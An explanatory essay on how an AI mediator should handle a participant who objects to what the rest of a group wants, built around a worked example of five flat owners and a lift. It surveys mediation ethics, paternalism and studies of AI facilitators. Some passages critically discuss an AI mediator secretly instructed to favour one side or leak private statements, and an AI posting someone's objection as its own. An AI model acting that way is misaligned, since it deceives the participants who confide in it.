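# How an AI mediator should treat a participant whose interests conflict with the group

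## Mediators, groups and the participant who objects

A mediator is a third party who helps people in conflict reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. Neighbours, companies, governments and courts all use mediators. DC Courts' *Small Claims Mediation*, a page for people with small money claims in Washington, D.C., describes the job as helping participants reach a "mutually acceptable" agreement. In the past few years, developers have built AI systems that do parts of this work. Some draft a statement for a whole group to endorse, some comment during meetings, and some propose settlements to two people in a dispute.

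People often want compatible things and only need a mediator's help to see it. Mediation is harder when one participant, the objector, stands to lose from what everyone else wants. The mediator, human or AI, must then argue with the objection, change the plan to meet it, or let the group go ahead regardless. Any of these can be the right response, but a mediator can also misuse any of them.

### Five owners and a lift

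Five people each own a flat in a building without a lift. Installing one would cost 100 (all amounts are in thousands). The four upper owners would gain from it, but the ground-floor owner would lose 10 because the shaft would block some of her light and the motor would make noise. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay 20.

| Owner | Value of the lift | Share of the cost | Net result |
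|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth floor | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Third floor | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Second floor | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| First floor | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Ground floor | −10 | 20 | −30 |
| All five | 120 | 100 | 20 |

Four owners gain from the lift, so a vote passes 4 to 1. The building as a whole is 20 better off, but that total combines a gain of 50 for the upper floors with a loss of 30 for one person, who has to pay for a lift she doesn't need and live beside it.

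*A Short Guide to Consensus Building*, a manual for groups that prefer broad agreement to majority rule, sets out most of the terms mediators use for a situation like hers. Her position, meaning what she demands, is "no lift". Her interests, the needs behind the demand, are daylight, quiet and the 20 she would rather keep. Mediators work hard to move from positions to interests because several outcomes might satisfy her interests, but only one satisfies her position.

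Her walk-away option, which negotiators call a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), is what she gets if there is no agreement. It depends on the building's rules. If a single refusal blocks the lift, she gets 0, and so does everyone else. If a majority can bind her, the vote goes through without her agreement and she gets −30. So even before mediation begins, she has a strong bargaining position under the first rule and almost none under the second.

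Consensus is agreement that everyone, or nearly everyone, says they can live with. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* recommends that the facilitator ask whether anyone can't live with the latest proposal. Anyone who objects then suggests a change that would make it acceptable to them and still meet the others' interests. An ordinary vote has no such step. As a warning, the guide describes a community meeting under formal rules of debate, where people drift out and those who remain pass a proposal by 55 percent to 45.

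But consensus protects an objector less than it first seems to. The manual advises groups to seek unanimity but settle for overwhelming agreement, because otherwise a holdout could blackmail the rest. A holdout is an objector who stays out of an emerging agreement because they expect to do better that way. Four owners out of five might well count as overwhelming. Their decision would differ from a bare vote only if they had first made a real effort to meet the fifth owner's interests.

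### Facilitators, arbitrators and convenors

A facilitator manages a group's discussion, including who speaks, whether people keep to the ground rules, and when it is time to decide. Mediators do this too, but they also work outside the discussion. They interview people beforehand, persuade reluctant ones to take part, and sometimes check afterwards whether everyone kept to the agreement. Many people use the two words interchangeably.

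Arbitration differs from mediation because the arbitrator hears both sides and then decides the case. AI is used for arbitration too. Resolution Systems Institute's *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* points readers to an AI arbitrator at the American Arbitration Association. (ADR, or alternative dispute resolution, means settling disputes outside a trial.) Some products that look similar neither mediate nor arbitrate. *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes software that advises one side, the employer. It assesses a workplace dispute against New Zealand employment law and drafts communications for the employer's managers.

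The convenor sets up the process and often pays for the mediator. Suppose the fourth-floor owner, who has the most to gain, hires someone to mediate over the lift. Practitioners disagree about how neutral a mediator can or should be, but *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* firmly advises that the mediator's contract should be with the entire group, and that whoever pays should not use the money to dictate the outcome. With an AI mediator, the convenor is typically the customer who chose the product and its settings. In a Teams video meeting, for instance, only organisers and presenters can switch the Facilitator agent on or off, according to Microsoft, so an ordinary participant who dislikes how it summarises them can't turn it off.

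### AI mediators in use and on trial

Some AI mediators write a text on the group's behalf. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. People type their opinions on a question such as lowering the voting age to 16, the system drafts a statement of common ground, and they criticise the draft and get a revised one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), some of whom built it, report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used related methods outside the laboratory with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Between April and July 2024, the participants arrived at joint statements with at least 84% agreement on each side. Even among people already committed to peacebuilding, a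 minority did not agree. Governments mostly use such tools to analyse what the public has told them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the example of Engaged California, a state programme that began with the question of how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. In July 2025, Washington, D.C. began using DELiberationIO, a Stanford and MIT platform whose AI questions each user in a Socratic dialogue, in city proceedings, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). DemocracyNext, in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, objects that people who use a consensus generator like the Habermas Machine never deal with one another directly. This protects an objector from being intimidated face to face, but it also means that nobody has to answer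 them in person.

Other systems take part in a live conversation. Microsoft's Facilitator takes notes, tracks the agenda, runs a timer and answers questions in the meeting chat, which is closer to administrative work than mediation. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines an AI-assisted moderator for online Deliberative Polls, where citizens discuss a public issue in small groups. More ambitious facilitators are still being tested. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues ran an experiment with 138 three-person groups. In two thirds of them, an AI read the chat and stepped in when it rated a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate message as likely to help. With the AI, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right answer to a hiring problem, compared with 32.6% without it. Language models seem to have trouble judging when to keep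 quiet. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared them with human experts on when to intervene in online discussions, and found that the models were too eager while the humans were cautious.

Dyspute.ai's mediator, Adri, handles two-party disputes too small to justify a human mediator's fee, such as a withheld deposit or a refund that never came. According to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, it interviews each party in a private chat, then immediately proposes a non-binding settlement. Each party can see how the other voted on the proposal, but not the other's private comments to Adri. Testers of the first version wanted a human involved, so since January 2026 a human mediator has been able to read everything and step in. The pilots were only starting to yield case data when the magazine spoke to the founder, and for now an experiment provides better evidence. In *AI Mediators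 Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had people play the seller in a heated dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. It was also better at finding deals that served both sides, but that difference was only marginally significant. An AI also played the buyer, and no professional mediator took part, so we don't yet know how the AI mediator would compare with a good human one when both parties are angry people.

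### Interests, facts and values

The ground-floor owner can accept every figure in the table and still end up 30 worse off. Her interests conflict with the others' because she loses from what benefits them.

A disagreement about facts can look like a conflict of interests, but better information can end it. For example, in the hiring problem that Córdova and colleagues used, there were ten facts about each candidate. Each member saw only six of them, and each member's six pointed to a different candidate. All three members earned a bonus if they unanimously chose the best candidate, so nobody gained from staying wrong, and they could settle the matter by pooling what they knew. This limits how far the 56.5% figure applies to objectors, because the AI helped people who all wanted the same result, while the ground-floor owner wants a different one from her neighbours.

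Disagreements about values are different again. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities. Two members of such a group might agree on what a famine-relief fund and an art museum would do with the money and still rank them differently. More facts may not change either person's mind. Paying one of them to give way would also seem odd, though it's an obvious option in the case of the lift.

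Real disputes usually combine misunderstandings with conflicting interests. In the jersey dispute that Hale and Gratch staged, the buyer believes the wrong jersey arrived, and the seller says the buyer misread the listing. That is a question of fact, but their interests also conflict over who ends up with the money, and each side can demand an apology. A mediator who mistakes a conflict of interests for a misunderstanding will keep explaining what the participant already understands.

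### Challenge, accommodate or sideline

A mediator challenges an objector by questioning their facts, reasoning or expectations so that they may reconsider. This takes little from the group beyond time, and an objector who was mistaken ends up better informed. Hale and Gratch told their human and AI mediators that one reason to step in was a demand the other party couldn't possibly meet. The burden on the objector is easier to miss. They have to defend themselves, often alone, and may give in because they are tired or embarrassed, in which case the agreement probably won't last. A challenge can also achieve only so much in a case like the lift. If the mediator convinces the ground-floor owner that the motor is silent and the shaft won't darken her flat at all, her loss of 10 disappears, but she still pays 20 for a lift that doesn't benefit her.

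Accommodating the objector means changing the proposal to serve her interests better. The group then has to accept extra expense, delay or a weaker plan. The upper owners gain 50 between them against her loss of 30, so they could do something for her and still come out ahead. But the first-floor owner gains only 5, and a change that takes away more than that produces a new objector. If objecting brings a better offer, other people may also raise objections they would otherwise not have made. To get that offer, the objector has to reveal what she needs, which the others can use when they bargain with her.

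Sidelining a participant means going ahead without their agreement or limiting their part in the process. A mediator can't do this to either side of a two-party dispute, because a settlement needs both signatures. In a group, it is often the quickest course. If the mediator sidelines the ground-floor owner, she bears the full 30 and has no say in how the others build the lift. The upper owners get what they wanted, but she has good reason to fight their next proposal, and they lose whatever they might have learned from her objection. But if a mediator never sidelined anyone, each participant would have a veto and could demand something in return for not using it.

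AI can also sideline people without anyone deciding to. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a city's transit plan, 200 of which raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary tool might merge those 200 into a generic "community impact" category or drop them. An official who read only the summary would not know that those 200 people had objected.

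## Neutrality and paternalism in a mediator

A mediator's obligations to each participant determine whether the mediator may press the ground-floor owner to accept the lift or should stop her neighbours from pressing her. Mediators have argued about these obligations for decades, usually in terms of neutrality, and part of the argument is about terminology.

### What the professional standards require

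The main American code, *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005), defines impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". A mediator who can't be impartial must decline the case, or withdraw if the problem emerges later.

The code defines self-determination as coming to a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" in which each party makes free and informed choices. This applies to the process as well as the outcome, so the parties also have a say in who mediates, how the sessions run and whether they stay. A mediator must not undermine self-determination to raise a settlement rate or earn a larger fee. But the code acknowledges that no mediator can personally ensure that every choice was free and informed.

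The 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them. A joint committee of the sponsoring organisations is now assessing them, according to a May 2026 American Arbitration Association column, *Mediation Standards of Conduct*. In *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, Best (2026) describes mediators who stretch a case over a full day so that tired people will settle in the evening. This tactic puts the most pressure on the last person to agree, and Best wants the standards to forbid it.

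The Model Standards don't call for a mediator to be neutral. According to the Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution?* (2025), some mediators take "neutral" to mean having no prior relationship with the parties, while others treat it as a synonym for "impartial". In the narrower sense that matters for the lift, a neutral mediator has no stake in the outcome and doesn't steer towards one.

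### Impartial but not neutral

In *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, Stulberg (2012) uses a rent dispute to distinguish impartiality from neutrality. A tenant has withheld two months' rent because the landlord painted the walls white instead of the agreed dark blue, which is no defence in most American jurisdictions. If the mediator tells the tenant this and turns straight to a payment plan, she is being impartial, because she would say the same to any tenant in that position and would be just as firm with a landlord who had failed to provide heating. But she is not being neutral, because she has decided how the case should end. As a result, the parties never consider a deal in which the tenant repaints at her own expense and the landlord forgives the arrears.

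The same thing can happen with the lift. Imagine a mediator who believes that a building should do whatever leaves its owners best off in total. The lift is worth 20 to the building and doing nothing is worth 0, so he leans on the ground-floor owner. He has nothing against her, and would lean on the fourth-floor owner if their figures were swapped. Another mediator believes that no one should end up worse off than they are today. The ground-floor owner's −30 fails that test, so this mediator leans on the other four. Both are impartial between persons, and yet the owners' choice of mediator has largely settled the dispute. (The opposite failure is possible too. A mediator with no view at all about lifts may keep interrupting the ground-floor owner because he finds her tiresome.)

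Stulberg objects to a mediator who is only impartial, because a rule may be unfair even when it is applied evenly. His neutral mediator can still bring up rules. For example, she can ask a husband why the official child support guidelines shouldn't govern what he pays. In the lift case, she could ask the upper owners whether they would accept a rule that put the whole loss on one of them. She may not treat the answer as settling the matter.

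### The 1981 exchange

The best-known argument over neutrality appeared in Susskind's *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (*Vermont Law Review*, 1981), which started from labour disputes. People assume a labour mediator did a good job if the union and employer are pleased with their agreement and it holds. Susskind thought this reasonable for labour mediation, where the law settles who represents whom and the two sides will meet again in a few years.

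In disputes over dams and power stations, it is often unclear who the parties are, they may never negotiate again, and what they decide may be irreversible. Everyone in the negotiation can therefore be happy with an agreement that harms people who weren't there, including future generations. The parties may also have unequal power, so that a powerful one insists on what it wants and the weaker ones sign because they would otherwise get nothing.

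Susskind concluded that environmental mediators should accept responsibility for ensuring that absent stakeholders are adequately represented and protected, that the agreement is as fair and stable as possible, and that it sets a good precedent. He thought they should probably refuse cases where power is too unequal for an acceptable agreement, and that they may have to build up a weaker party's ability to negotiate. He also asked how anyone could "chastise, sue, or fire" a mediator who failed in these duties. At the time there was hardly any way to do so.

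Practice in Susskind's own cases was far from this ideal. In one, a congressman named Wirth mediated a dispute over a dam between the Denver Water Board, the federal Environmental Protection Agency and environmental groups. The Water Board got its permit, and the environmentalists got guaranteed stream flows and their legal fees. Local environmental groups joined only after the major players had agreed on the basics, and the ratepayers, who might one day face water shortages, chose no one to speak for them. Susskind found that the mediators in all three of his cases were "not neutral in the usual sense". They looked for trades and used the momentum of the talks to press holdouts, and none seemed very concerned about outsiders. So they were already steering the talks, though more towards a settlement than towards fairness.

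Stulberg, in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that the new duties would destroy what makes a mediator useful. People negotiate because they need someone else's cooperation. A mediator can help if they confide in her about such things as their real priorities, the trades they would accept and the disagreements on their own side. But they can safely confide only in someone who has no power to insist on a result and no preference for one. Once a mediator has a duty to produce a particular kind of result, the parties have to limit what they tell her. They may also wonder whether she arranged the agenda or the meeting times to make things awkward for whoever disagrees with her.

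Stulberg then attacked the duties themselves, arguing that a mediator can't protect absent people because she doesn't know who they all are or what they would have wanted. If mediation leaves them exposed, society should use another procedure. She also can't guarantee that the parties have found every possible joint gain. She would have to examine every technical option and the preferences of everyone affected, and even then, nobody has authorised her to block an agreement for falling short. As for irreversibility, a wage settlement can hold back public transport and worsen air pollution for years, but nobody expects the labour mediator to prevent that.

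Stulberg did accept a limit. If an employer and a union agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, the mediator should press them on whether it is legal, whether they would want everyone to act on the same principle, and whether it serves their own interests. If they persist, she can withdraw, but in his view she then acts as a moral agent and no longer as a mediator.

The argument about trust is the best part of Stulberg's reply, as the lift example shows. Suppose the ground-floor owner tells the mediator privately that she would give in if the others paid her share. A mediator committed to maximising the building's total gain now knows her price and has a reason to use it. But having no preference may not make a mediator trustworthy. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose work appears in the Harvard Gazette's *Which side are you on?* (2002), considered a mediator who favours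 neither side and only wants to avoid a war. Such a mediator has a strong incentive to tell one side that the other will fight, whether or not it's true. That incentive remains even though the Model Standards forbid a mediator to knowingly misrepresent a material fact.

Kydd's mediator isn't fully neutral in the sense used above, because he has a stake in reaching a deal, as many real mediators do. Stulberg's own ideal mediator constantly reminds the parties of their commitment to move towards an agreement. If one refusal blocks the lift, the ground-floor owner is content with no agreement, and a mediator who sees that outcome as failure will put most of the pressure on her.

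Susskind's duties have a different weakness for anyone who hopes they will protect objectors, because protecting absent people can count against someone who is present and objecting. The people missing from the owners' meeting might include a future buyer who uses a wheelchair. A mediator who took responsibility for that buyer would have one more reason to want the lift.

### What changed in thirty years

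Susskind and Stulberg debated again on a 2011 conference panel, published as *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012). Susskind said that a good outcome is fair in the parties' eyes, efficient, stable and wise, with wise roughly meaning that the parties used the information available to them. He would pursue this mainly by asking questions, such as whether an excluded group should see the draft before anyone signs it, but he would not speak for absent people himself. Stulberg asked what he would do if divorcing parents refused to let anyone represent their 14-year-old daughter. Susskind answered that he would try to persuade them, but could insist only by leaving.

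Stulberg still held that a mediator must be neutral about the outcome, though not about the process. He accepted fairness, efficiency and stability, but rejected wisdom as a standard brought in from outside. His 2012 article sets out six conditions for the process:

- Each participant is able to choose freely.
- Nobody can permanently sign away a basic freedom.
- The terms could, in principle, withstand publicity.
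- People whom the result affects can take part and raise what matters to them.
- Participants have a way to get adequate information.
- People with deeply opposed values can take part without first changing them.

Stulberg argues that if all six hold and the mediator is neutral, whatever the participants agree on is just. He takes this from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it pure procedural justice, meaning that there is no separate test of the right result and a fair procedure makes the result fair.

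By this point they would mediate in much the same way. Both would question a bad agreement, and both might walk out on a terrible one. They still disagree about whether the mediator has failed when a good process produces a bad agreement. Susskind also never gave up on even-handedness. The Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Mediator Engagement in Politics* quotes his later warning that mediators who join marches or sign petitions will lose the trust of people who disagree with them.

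Bernard Mayer, the third panellist, thought the other two overestimated what mediators can do. In his view, mediators can't guarantee a fair result or avoid influencing the outcome, and fairness depends more on the system's design than on the mediator's stance. He cited an Alaskan study of child protection cases, which randomly assigned some families to get up to three hours of preparation with the mediator before the session. Those families had better discussions and reached agreements that lasted longer.

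### Does neutrality favour the stronger side?

Stulberg's conditions barely cover bargaining power. He mentions that a stronger party may refuse to discuss what the weaker one cares about. He calls this a practical problem, not one of justice, but the lift case suggests it is both.

Suppose the upper owners can pay the ground-floor owner compensation. If she can block the lift by refusing, she will accept no less than 30, which just offsets her loss, and the others can afford up to 50 between them. If a majority can bind her, they don't have to pay anything, and she would be better off accepting 1 than losing the vote. A mediator who only helps people find terms they will accept could therefore end up with a payment of 40 in a building where she has a veto and 1 in a building where the majority decides, even though the flats, the owners and the lift are identical. A neutral mediator preserves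 whatever bargaining power the majority or the objector already has under the rules.

Mayer (2012), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, argues that no way of mediating affects everyone equally. Stepping in to stop one person dominating another shifts power towards the weaker one, and holding back may help the stronger. He also describes a less obvious bias that arises when a large law firm regularly sends a mediator work and the small firm on the other side never will again. The mediator then has much more to lose by offending the large firm. The American Arbitration Association column warns that a mediator who protects a less powerful party may breach the professional code by appearing partial, even if they meant no wrong.

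Other critics looked at who tends to be weaker. Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin, who studied community mediation sessions, argued in 1991 that whoever tells their story first tends to set the terms of the discussion, and the next speaker spends their time denying that story. If the fourth-floor owner opens with neighbours who struggle on the stairs, the ground-floor owner begins as the person standing in their way, and giving her equal time doesn't undo that. Richard Delgado and colleagues argued in 1985 that people act on prejudice more readily in informal settings than in a courtroom, where the formality reminds them of public ideals of equality. In a 1991 critique of compulsory custody mediation in California, Trina Grillo argued that mediators discouraged anger and talk of past wrongs, which disadvantaged women with good reason to be angry.

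The MetroCourt study, conducted in Albuquerque in the early 1990s, tested this kind of claim. Researchers compared small claims cases that went to mediation with others that went to a judge, measuring the amount paid relative to the amount claimed. Claimants from ethnic minorities, most of them Hispanic, did worse than white claimants, and the gap was larger in mediation. The gap in mediation disappeared when both mediators were also from ethnic minorities. The evidence of a disadvantage for women was much weaker.

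This is good evidence that informality can cost some people money, but it doesn't isolate neutrality as the cause. Mediators may have been biased, or they may have stood by while a more confident party got a better deal. Those failures call for opposite remedies, since a biased mediator should intervene less and a passive one more. In mediation's defense, minority participants in Albuquerque were often satisfied with it, and people may willingly trade money for an apology or a quick end to the matter. But satisfaction is weak evidence when someone doesn't know what a court would have given them. Stulberg worries about a tenant who accepts her deposit back without knowing that the law entitles her to three times as much. His condition that parties be adequately informed would protect her, but it wouldn't help the ground-floor owner under majority rule, who already understands her situation.

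### When protection is paternalist

A mediator who wants to help a participant may become paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will serve that person's welfare, interests or values. Lying can qualify, as can withholding information that the person has a right to. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interfering with how someone makes a decision. This definition suits mediators better because they can't force anyone to do anything but can influence a choice in many ways.

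People often run together three things a mediator might do about an objector.

| What the mediator does | Whose freedom it limits | Whose good it serves | Is it paternalist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the objector from the group | The group's | The objector's | Not if the objector wants it |
| Protects the objector from their own choice | The objector's | The objector's | Yes, unless they consent |
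| Protects the group from the objector | The objector's | The group's | No |

Stopping the upper owners from shouting down the ground-floor owner protects her from the group. She wants the help, so the mediator isn't overriding her wishes. The upper owners may complain that the mediator is partial, but not that it is paternalistic, because it isn't restraining them for their own good.

Suppose instead that she wants to give in because she is fond of her neighbours, and says she will pay her 20 and accept the lift. A soft paternalist would interfere only to find out whether she understands the terms and is choosing freely. The standard example is John Stuart Mill's man about to cross a damaged bridge. Someone may stop him to check that he knows about the damage, but must let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist might refuse to record her agreement even after she had confirmed it.

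Philosophers also distinguish interference with someone's means from interference with their ends. If a participant wants to keep her daylight but has approved a shaft that will block it, a weak paternalist would correct the mistake, while a strong paternalist would go further and overrule her because he thinks she values her neighbours' goodwill too highly. Stulberg gives the example of a juvenile court mediator who insists that a 14-year-old do two hours of homework every evening without text messages. This might well be good for the girl, but Stulberg thinks it insults her dignity.

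Paternalism can also push an objector towards agreement. If the mediator hides a better alternative from the ground-floor owner because he thinks she will be happier once the quarrel is over, he is overriding her for her own good. Protecting her from the group is also paternalistic if she doesn't want the protection. Suppose the neighbours offer her 5 to sign and she would accept, but the mediator refuses to pass on the offer because he thinks it exploits her. Philosophers call this impure paternalism because he restricts the neighbours as well as the person he is protecting.

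Overruling her so that the others can have their lift isn't paternalist, so it needs a different defence. Mill's principle, quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), allows power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The upper owners have lived without a lift until now, so her refusal denies them a gain of 50, which isn't obviously a harm. The case for overruling her has to rest on something else, such as the building's voting rules or what the owners owe one another. A mediator who tells her that giving in will be good for her may be avoiding having to make that case. One test is whether he would still say it if the lift were worth nothing to the other four.

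A mediator can influence a group without refusing or concealing anything. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the word "nudge", argue that every way of presenting options makes some of them more likely to be chosen, so whoever presents them can't avoid influencing the choice. This applies to a mediator who drafts proposals. If his draft includes the lift, the owners are more likely to approve it than if they had to add it themselves, even though they have the same options either way. Whether this is paternalist depends on whom he is trying to help. It isn't neutral if he chose the draft to favour one result, whoever benefits.

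### When the mediator is an AI

The distinction between impartiality and neutrality applies equally to software. An AI could apply the same rule to every owner without favouritism and still settle the dispute by its choice of rule. Some of the other arguments do change when the mediator is an AI.

Stulberg said that nobody could examine enough options or preferences to be sure of finding the best outcome. That objection is weaker against a system that can compare, in seconds, thousands of ways to share the cost of a lift, although the system would still depend on what the owners told it. He also asked who had authorised the mediator to insist on the best outcome. Greater computing power does not answer that question and, if anything, makes it more pressing, since participants may find it hard to argue with a recommendation that appears to be based on everything relevant.

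Scale matters more, because one AI system could carry a slight preference for compromise into thousands of disputes at once. A human mediator with the same preference affects only her own cases, and the mediator down the road may lean the other way. In Albuquerque the ethnic gap depended on who was mediating, so the court could at least assign different mediators, but with a single AI system there may be no alternative. Susskind's worry about precedent also becomes more serious. If an AI keeps suggesting that ground-floor owners accept 10, people may come to think of 10 as the going rate, even though no court or legislature chose it.

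An AI mediator's lack of a professional licence matters less than one might expect, because the Model Standards allow anyone to mediate if the parties are satisfied with their competence. Some American states do run rosters and complaints procedures, and in Britain the Civil Mediation Council began consulting on a code of professional practice in March 2026, according to New Law Journal's *Professional code of conduct for mediators under consultation* (2026). An AI has no reputation to lose in such a process, so any penalty has to reach the developer or the convenor. A more serious loss is the safeguard that both Susskind and Stulberg fell back on, which is that a human mediator can refuse to go on with an agreement she finds shameful. Software will refuse only if somebody has built it to, and the convenor may have good reason not to want that.

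Stulberg's defence of neutrality depends on the ground-floor owner being able to confide in someone who can't use what she says against her. The hardest problem for this defence is the convenor's power over the mediator's instructions. A human mediator hired by the fourth-floor owner may feel some pressure to please him, but she has her own professional duties and can refuse an improper request. If he sets up an AI mediator instead, he may be able to tell it to favour the lift or to report what his neighbour says in private, and it could still be polite to her throughout. The Model Standards already require a mediator to disclose any conflict of interest that could reasonably raise a question about impartiality, and instructions like these would surely count. Unless the ground-floor owner can find out what the instructions are, she would be wise to tell the AI no more than she would tell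 the fourth-floor owner himself.

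## Finding out that someone objects, and why

So far the ground-floor owner has opposed the lift openly. But she might have said nothing at the owners' meeting, and a mediator would then have had no objection to respond to.

### Why people keep quiet

Managers often mistake silence for agreement, according to *Facilitator's Guide to Participatory Decision-Making* (Kaner, 2014). They sum up the discussion, ask whether everyone agrees, wait a few seconds and move on without learning what the quiet people thought. A spoken "yes" can be almost as uninformative, because some people say it to look like team players, and few want to be the one who prolongs the meeting by saying "no".

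In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after everyone else in the room, all secretly working for him, had given the same wrong answer. People often went along with the group, but much less often if even one other person gave a different answer. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, connect this result to the spiral of silence, a theory that people speak up when they think others share their view and keep quiet when they think they are in the minority, which makes the minority look even smaller. The first-floor owner, who gains only 5 from the lift, might have doubts and never find out that her downstairs neighbour shares them.

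In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous. A single challenger can therefore free others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

### What dissent does for a group

Nemeth's experiments suggest that dissent works better when the dissenter means it. In one, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant thought she was discussing a compensation case with other people, but the experimenters had written all the others' arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the payment should be low. In some sessions a third argued for a high payment, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, and he used the same arguments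 in both cases. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for the view they already held. In the paper's own follow-up, which measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, a sincere dissenter did better than three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who everybody knew held the view he was asked to argue.

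This is awkward for AI mediators because an AI has no personal stake in the group's decision. When it argues against the majority, it is playing devil's advocate unless it is passing on somebody's real opinion.

Sincere dissent can help even when the dissenter is mistaken. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied puzzles that a group can solve only by pooling its members' facts, like the hiring problem that Córdova and colleagues used. Groups are bad at this. In the original 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were scattered. People tend to bargain over the preferences they arrived with. When they discuss the facts, they mostly repeat what everyone already knows or what supports their own favourite.

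Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Judged on all the facts, one candidate was the best and the other three were equally good. Groups that began by agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even if all three members were wrong, and more often still if one of them was right. A lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making people discuss the candidates more intensively.

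As in the hiring problem, nobody in those groups stood to lose from the right answer. The upper owners could learn a lot from the ground-floor owner, such as where better to put the shaft, and still want a lift that leaves her worse off.

### When an AI speaks for the objector

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat system for people who are afraid to contradict a more powerful majority. The objector sends the AI a private message, and the AI rewrites it and posts it as its own opinion. If no message arrives, the AI posts a gentle counterargument of its own, so the others can't tell which of its posts come from a person. The AI posts after about every eight human messages.

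*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes an experiment on this design with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups. Each group of three "seniors" and one "junior" had to choose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors would decide whether he or she got a bonus. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In some groups the AI could relay the junior's messages, and in the rest it only produced its own counterarguments.

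| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI that also relays the junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was supposed to protect juniors, but they felt less safe and more excluded with it than with no AI. The interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose idea was ignored could hardly defend it without revealing whose it was. Other juniors complained that the AI made them sound too formal or posted their point too late, and one participant wondered who would be responsible if the AI's argument changed the decision. Only about a dozen juniors used each version, and they were playing a role, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the fall in psychological safety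 was large.

The ground-floor owner would lose even more by letting an AI speak for her. The AI couldn't hide her identity, because only one person lives on the ground floor. More importantly, her objection is a claim on her neighbours. If she says she will lose her light, they have to answer her and can offer her something in return, but if the AI remarks that some residents may value daylight, the neighbours have nobody to answer or compensate. The AI would also mislead the upper owners about whose opinion they were reading, which is hard to reconcile with a mediator's duty not to misrepresent material facts.

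Relaying an objection might still be worthwhile for someone who could lose her job by speaking up. In most other cases, it seems better for the AI to help the objector write the message and let her post it herself. Similarly, one junior in the experiment would have kept using the AI as support but not as a substitute.

The AI's own counterarguments fared better than Nemeth's work would suggest. One participant said the counterarguments made them feel less like the only one who stood out. Perhaps artificial dissent does little to improve the majority's thinking but makes a real dissenter less lonely. Across the whole experiment, though, the group's decision matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time, so a junior could feel more included without gaining influence.

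### Adding arguments and calling on quiet people

A bot can also supply objections that nobody present has raised. Vuk and colleagues collected arguments about AI in healthcare from 66 European experts and gave the list to a language model. At three set times during ten-minute chats among four or five people, their bot picked an argument the group hadn't raised and asked whether they had considered it. In the first experiment, with 1,786 participants, groups covered about 16.2 different arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. In the second, with 2,611 participants, groups whose bot was openly labelled as an AI moderator covered 16.6, compared with 15.4 without a bot.

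But the bot didn't get quieter people to contribute a larger share. In the second experiment, participants who had the bot felt they had less opportunity to take part, and in most versions they also rated the discussion as less representative. A list prepared in advance can also miss one person's specific reasons for objecting. In the lift dispute, it would probably include noise and daylight, but not that this owner works nights and sleeps next to the planned shaft.

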